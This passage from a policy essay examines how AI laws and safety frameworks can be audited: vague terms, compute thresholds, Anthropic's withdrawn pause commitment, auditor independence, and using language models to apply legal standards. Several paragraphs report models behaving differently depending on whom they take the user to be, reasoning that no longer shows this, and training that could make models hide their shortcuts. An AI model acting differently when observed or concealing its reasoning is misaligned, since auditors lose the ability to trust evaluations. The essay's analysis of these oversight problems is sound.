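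A numerical threshold makes a commitment checkable but not necessarily useful. In August 2025 xAI published a *Risk Management Framework* that allowed deployment only if a model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. An auditor could check this quickly, but a model that lied 49 times in 100 would pass.

### When the company changes the criterion

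Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if a model reached a danger threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) lists this decision among critics' complaints about the company.

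Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that one company's pause would do little good if others continued. That may be correct, and it is better for a company to openly withdraw a promise it no longer intends to keep than to break it. Whatever the motive, auditors lost a pass-or-fail test. In January, a reviewer who found a model over the threshold without its safeguards could have checked whether the company had stopped, as its policy promised. By March, the policy no longer contained that promise.

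The IAASB's standard limits a client's ability to change the terms of an engagement partway through, but neither it nor the state laws stop a company from rewriting its own policy between engagements. California's law, which was already in force in February, and the Illinois act both require a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the developer doesn't need anyone's permission. Once the Illinois audits begin, a company could weaken its framework between audits and still receive clean reports in both 2028 and 2029, and a reader who compared only the conclusions would see no change.

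Legislators could easily close much of this gap by requiring each audit report to list every commitment the developer has removed or loosened since the last report, and to state whether the developer would have passed under the old version. Auditors could do both without making judgements about safety.

### Proposals for frontier audits

Researchers have begun to work out what such an audit should involve. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider questions such as who should conduct a review, what information the reviewers should see and how much the company should publish, and offer options for each, from minimal to comprehensive. They think companies can manage most of the costs and security risks of reviews by borrowing practices from other industries. Their reviewer, like the Illinois auditor, starts from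 the company's framework, so the review can only be as demanding as that framework.

Amodei proposed a more intrusive arrangement in September 2026, when he called for companies to slow improvements to their models. Outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and could publish their findings. Krywko (2026) reports objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also worries that evaluators working inside a company will befriend the staff and stop criticising them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Anthropic could redact sensitive material, though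 it could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

These objections conflict because auditors may miss what matters if they stay outside the company, but working inside it may reduce the independence that makes their reports useful. Rotating the evaluators, or having someone other than the company pay them, would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

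Model behaviour complicates audits. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported in August that frontier models behave differently depending on who they take the user to be. They tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously and to reason at greater length. The effects were small on average, but auditors want to know how a model treats ordinary users. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that sampling real use doesn't let evaluators anticipate problems.

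Just Security proposes judging these schemes by whether a regulator could use the rule to evaluate a company against something other than the company's own choices. The White House accord fails this test. California's law passes it on incident reports and published documents but fails it on thresholds. The Illinois audit adds someone who can inspect the company but who has almost no outside criteria to apply, apart from whatever the profession accepts as best practice.

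OpenAI's published blueprint for federal regulation relies on a pool of private assessors that would have to be built from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the blueprint's apparent list of obligations is really a sequence in which some steps, including third-party audits, depend on unstated prerequisites. Chiodo thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it lacks. Developers in Illinois will need audit teams from January 2028.

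## Does open wording keep requirements useful as AI changes?

Lawmakers sometimes have a good reason to leave a term undefined. AI changes faster than parliaments can amend laws, so a precise rule written for the technology its drafters knew can become outdated.

Suppose that in 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, the EU had replaced "meaningful information about the logic involved" with a rule that every refused applicant must receive a SHAP score for each input. SHAP was a year old and already respected. A lender with a forty-input scorecard could still follow that rule sensibly. But another lender might now use a language model to read each applicant's bank statements and payslips. That model's inputs are thousands of word fragments, so the lender could comply by sending a list of thousands of tiny scores, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. The GDPR's actual wording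 covers both lenders, and applicants of either can rely on the ruling in CK's case.

An outdated rule can also do harm. If a 2024 rule had required a model's written reasoning to contain no signs of cheating, and auditors had counted the signs, the easiest way to comply would have been to train the model not to mention its shortcuts. Google's accidental penalty had roughly this effect. A looser duty to keep reasoning informative would not give developers that incentive.

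So open wording can still apply after the technology changes, but the word "meaningful" stays useful to an auditor only if somebody keeps updating the test for it. Nobody has yet settled, for example, what a meaningful account of a language model's refusal would contain.

### A number that aged

The AI Act shows how a precise rule can fall behind. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An auditor with the training records can check that. But the figure reflects the technology of 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months.

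An old computing threshold can miss capable models and catch weaker ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. If a model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, an equally capable one would take about 7 × 10²³ in 2026, well below the threshold. A company with a larger budget and poorer methods could cross the threshold with a model far behind the best.

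Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. It should fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to cover every model that could do a particular kind of harm, but rise if it is meant to cover only the leading models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. California, New York and Illinois already use 10²⁶.

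The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission can do so without new legislation. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also backed a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

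The Commission moved faster on a number it had put in guidance. In April 2025 it proposed that a model trained with more than 10²² operations and able to generate text or images would typically count as "general-purpose". Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, quotes the Commission's view that the amount of computing is "an imperfect proxy" but the best available for legal certainty. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that the final guidelines, published that July, raised the figure tenfold to 10²³. This suggests that where lawmakers put a number, and how much procedure it takes to change it, can matter as much as its precision.

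The Act also limits the damage an outdated threshold can do. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Under *Recital 111*, the Commission should also be able to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Both routes bring back the case-by-case judgement that the threshold was meant to avoid, but only for disputed models.

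### Starting with principles

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) work out when regulators should prefer open wording for frontier AI. They contrast principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with rules, such as a duty to test every model for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. These correspond roughly to Kaplow's standards and rules, and Schuett and colleagues also treat them as two ends of a spectrum. A regulator can choose a different point on the spectrum for each requirement, and a statute can be more or less specific than a regulation or a voluntary technical standard.

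Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start mostly with principles, have regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. As good practices emerge and expertise grows, the requirements should become more specific. Some could be rules already, such as a list of the information developers must report about their models. Others should stay abstract, including controls on training data, because researchers don't yet understand all the risks a dataset can pose. Schuett and colleagues would not rely on standards bodies to fill in the details of these abstract requirements, since those bodies may lack both the expertise and access to the data.

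The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- Risks from frontier AI change quickly and are poorly understood.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
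- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Few of these reasons for open wording apply to credit scoring. Lenders have used scoring models for decades, and American regulators long ago published two methods for choosing which reasons to give in a refusal letter. Schuett and colleagues limit their proposal to frontier developers and want a lighter regime for systems whose risks are smaller and better understood. Adaptability is therefore a much weaker reason for legislators to leave "explainable" open for lenders than for developers of new language models.

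The last two assumptions are also open to question for frontier AI. Judging a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, is probably easier than writing a protocol for every model. But the regulator still has to decide how safe is enough, and the next auditor can apply the standard behind an approval only if the regulator publishes its reasons.

Schuett and colleagues point out that a few rich companies can afford lawyers. But in Kotowski and colleagues' model, large firms are the ones that can gain by holding back at first. Principles give them that opportunity unless the regulator intervenes early.

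American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with specific requirements for power plants that were meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. These requirements were burdensome and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, so from the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles. An important difference, Schuett and colleagues note, is that regulators initially knew more than industry because the US military had developed nuclear technology. This makes the example more worrying for anyone who wants detailed AI rules now, because even regulators with that expertise wrote rules that needed replacing.

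### Does anyone fill in the meaning?

Moving from principles to rules requires a capable regulator. Schuett and colleagues think regulators will need information from developers, powers to investigate, and freedom to correct practices that violate the principles. They suggest some officials might work permanently in developers' offices.

The EU now has much of the legal power but few people to use it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If tens of models count as systemic risks, that leaves perhaps one or two people for each.

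The record on definitions is poor. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, sets out what happened to the harmonised standards:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for standards on high-risk systems |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| October 2026 | The first standard appears, on quality management |

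The others are still in development, and the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

For some terms, the drafters expected others to supply the values as well as the methods. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms to rights, such as how much bias is acceptable. Standards bodies and regulators are supposed to develop metrics and acceptable levels over time. An auditor who has to report before those exist must either use the provider's metrics and levels or choose their own.

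One undefined term in the AI Act could let old systems escape new requirements even as the technology changes. The high-risk duties will cover a system already on the market before they start to apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The threshold for a "significant change" was still undefined in Lexgo's *AI Act Reloaded*, a legal commentary on the 2026 amendments. Suppose a software firm sells a credit model in November 2027 and retrains it every month on new data. The firm could treat each update as minor and stay outside Article 13 for years, even if the model in 2030 shared almost nothing with the original.

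"Meaningful information" was not defined until nearly seven years after the GDPR began to apply. Open wording lets lawmakers update a requirement later, but someone still needs the authority, staff and occasion to do so, as with the 10²⁵ threshold. If nobody acts, a precise rule becomes visibly wrong, while an open one still seems current and companies decide what it means. Governments can at least object to a visible error, as France and Germany did.

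### Ways of adding precision later

Lawmakers can leave the wording of a duty open and still arrange for its meaning to become clearer. The table shows six ways to do this for the invented credit model, which must be "sufficiently transparent" to loan officers. None of the entries is real law.

| Method | What it might add | What an auditor could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | Reasons that omit the deciding factor are not enough | Fail the clearest cases |
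| Guidance | Officers should be able to predict what would reverse a score | Cite it and ask the firm to justify any departure |
| Safe harbour | A firm complies if its reasons match the model in 90% of cases | Pass firms above the mark and assess the rest another way |
| Published definition | The firm treats 80% as sufficient and explains why | Test against 80% and question the explanation |
| Minimum test | Every firm must run the matching test on each new version | Fail a firm that skipped it |
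| Review date | The matching test lapses after three years unless the regulator renews it | Check that the test is still in force |

Court rulings have the most authority, since companies and auditors can't ignore them. But a court can interpret a phrase only when somebody brings a case, and it answers the questions that case raises. CK's dispute concerned a credit score built from socio-demographic data, so much remains unclear about how the ruling applies to a language model that reads bank statements.

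**Regulators' guidance** can come sooner and go into more detail. For example, one measure in the EU's GPAI Code of Practice requires developers to define and allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the measure from its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and its purpose, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It then turns the result into a detailed checklist that an auditor can use to ask who holds each responsibility.

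The report also covers a measure on promoting a "healthy risk culture", but offers only priorities for putting it into practice, on the grounds that the allocation of responsibilities needed the most clarification. Auditors can check an organisation chart much more easily than a culture, however, so guidance that concentrates on responsibilities may reinforce the drift towards documents.

Guidance is also easy to withdraw. When the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance in bulk, any auditor who had relied on it immediately lost a criterion. But being easy to change is an advantage when technology changes fast, as the move in the training-compute threshold from 10²² to 10²³ operations shows. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) predicts that the GPAI guidelines will keep changing with the technology.

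**Presumptions and safe harbours** settle the ordinary cases and leave the unusual ones open. A presumption, like the one at 10²⁵ operations, applies unless someone proves otherwise. A safe harbour protects a company that follows a specified method, without requiring everyone to use it. The two published methods for choosing reasons under Regulation B are close to safe harbours. Companies have an incentive to stay just on the favourable side of the line. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations and hope that the Commission does not designate its model individually.

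Further criteria could make that harder. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. A biased model with millions of users might then qualify as a systemic risk even if its training used little compute. But each extra criterion makes the test harder to apply, and the February note listed work on systemic-risk criteria among the lower priorities.

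**A duty to publish and justify definitions** suits terms that no regulator is ready to define. Europe's platform audits partly do this, since they revealed that Meta relies on users' stated age but didn't require it to explain why. An explanation would have given critics something to test, such as evidence on how often children lie about their age. This method depends most on outsiders, because if no regulator, competitor or campaigner reads the definitions, publishing them may only help other companies find the most lenient one.

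Including minimum tests in an open duty guarantees some evidence without treating that evidence as conclusive. New York City's hiring law does this in effect, by requiring impact ratios and leaving the question of discrimination to other laws. The main risk is that companies and readers mistake the minimum for the whole duty. A carelessly written minimum can also produce worthless evidence, as when an auditor ran a hiring tool's calculation on random scores. The study of DNA software recommended that drafters define the minimum for compliance, which would have excluded such data.

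Researchers have begun to draft tests like these for the AI Act. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, sort the Act's duties into eleven requirements and break each into activities an assessor can carry out. They distinguish *controls*, such as checking that a procedure exists, from *tests* of how the system behaves. They meant the list to change along with guidance, standards and testing methods, and accept that the duties could be divided differently.

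The balance between tests and controls varies a good deal across requirements. For technical robustness, five of the seven activities are tests, including feeding the system extreme cases and paying people to attack it. For human oversight, all seven are controls. An assessor would confirm that an operator can take over at any time, but wouldn't measure whether operators notice when they should. Some of the checks also use open wording. One test checks whether a model's confidence scores are "appropriately aligned" with its performance, and the assessor still has to decide how closely. Buscemi and colleagues have reduced the number of questions an auditor must answer alone, but a regulator would need to add pass marks.

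Review dates make someone reconsider a test before it becomes useless. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 required the Commission to reassess its list of high-risk uses every year. The computing threshold has no such timetable, only a duty to act "when necessary", which is itself an open-ended standard. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose reviewing the threshold regularly, with continuing assessment by regulators and experts.

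Setting a review date doesn't guarantee a decision, as the missed deadlines for standards show. A date works better if missing it has an automatic consequence. If the test lapses, the regulator is under pressure to act, but a company could lobby for delay and face no test in the meantime. It might be safer to keep the old test in force and require the regulator to publish its reasons for leaving it unchanged.

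A regulator could combine these methods by requiring lenders to run a minimum test, reviewing the test every three years, and letting a lender use a different one if it publishes evidence that the alternative is at least as good. Researchers haven't agreed on suitable tests for frontier models, so published definitions and frequent guidance seem more realistic there for now. Solarova and colleagues want much more technical testing in platform audits, but they warn that standardising too much would produce frameworks that can't adapt to different platforms.

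### Could AI models apply the open wording?

Law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that technology could remove the need to choose between clear rules and open-ended standards. Lawmakers would state a general goal, and machines would turn it into a specific command for each situation, which they call a "micro-directive". If the law required safe driving, for instance, a driver's dashboard might show a speed suited to the current road and weather. The command would be as clear as a rule, because the driver would know it before acting, and would fit the situation as well as a standard.

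A lender could use a language model in the same way. Before sending a refusal letter, it would ask the model whether the letter gives "meaningful information" and revise it until the answer was yes. Kaplow's objection to open-ended standards, that everyone has to pay to interpret them repeatedly, would be much weaker if each interpretation cost a few cents.

In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) tested whether models could apply a legal standard. A fiduciary, such as a financial adviser, must act in the client's interests, and no list of rules fully captures what that requires. Using thousands of labels built from US court opinions, Nay found that OpenAI's latest model at the time was right 78% of the time and its previous release 73%. A model from 2020 scored 27%, worse than guessing. Those models are several generations old, and today's would very probably score higher.

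A model's accuracy at predicting court opinions is easiest to measure where courts have already decided many cases. Judges have interpreted fiduciary duties for centuries, but the Court of Justice has only recently begun to interpret "meaningful information". A model or an auditor assessing a borderline letter under that term would have few rulings to go on, but the model's answer might sound as confident as one about fiduciary duties.

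Writing a requirement as software does not make its meaning certain either. Nay cites a 2013 experiment in which 52 programmers separately automated simple speed limits. When researchers ran the programs on the same driving data, the number and type of tickets differed significantly. Developers who instruct a model to enforce a word like "meaningful" will probably disagree more than those programmers did.

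Recent evidence gives reason for caution about whether a model would judge letters consistently. In 2026, Young classified the same reasoning in three ways and got noticeably different results, although the question was much narrower than whether a letter is meaningful. Transluce's research on how models treat different users suggests that a model might also judge a famous bank's letter differently from the same words sent by a small lender. An auditor could check for this by swapping the names and running the model again.

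A model that always gives the same verdict on the same letter could still be consistently wrong. Every lender that relied on it would then make the same mistake, whereas separate human auditors at least make different mistakes.

Automated judgements are also easy to game. Suppose a model wrongly approves 5% of uninformative letters, and a lender writes 20 versions of an uninformative letter. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The lender could automate this for every refusal and send only versions that passed. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring lenders to log every attempt, or by having the auditor run a different model on a sample of letters.

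Updating the model complicates the argument that open wording keeps requirements useful as AI changes. If the regulator fixes one version, the model's reading of "meaningful" will become outdated much as a written rule does. If the developer can replace the model at any time, the requirement may change between audits without anyone announcing or defending the change. An auditor would need the exact version, instructions and inputs just to reproduce last year's verdict.

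Language models seem more useful for applying a definition someone has already chosen. For example, a regulator could require a refusal letter to name a change that would have reversed the decision. A language model could then sort 10,000 letters by whether they name one, and people could check a sample of its results. The auditor would have to rerun the scoring model to check whether each change would really have reversed the decision.
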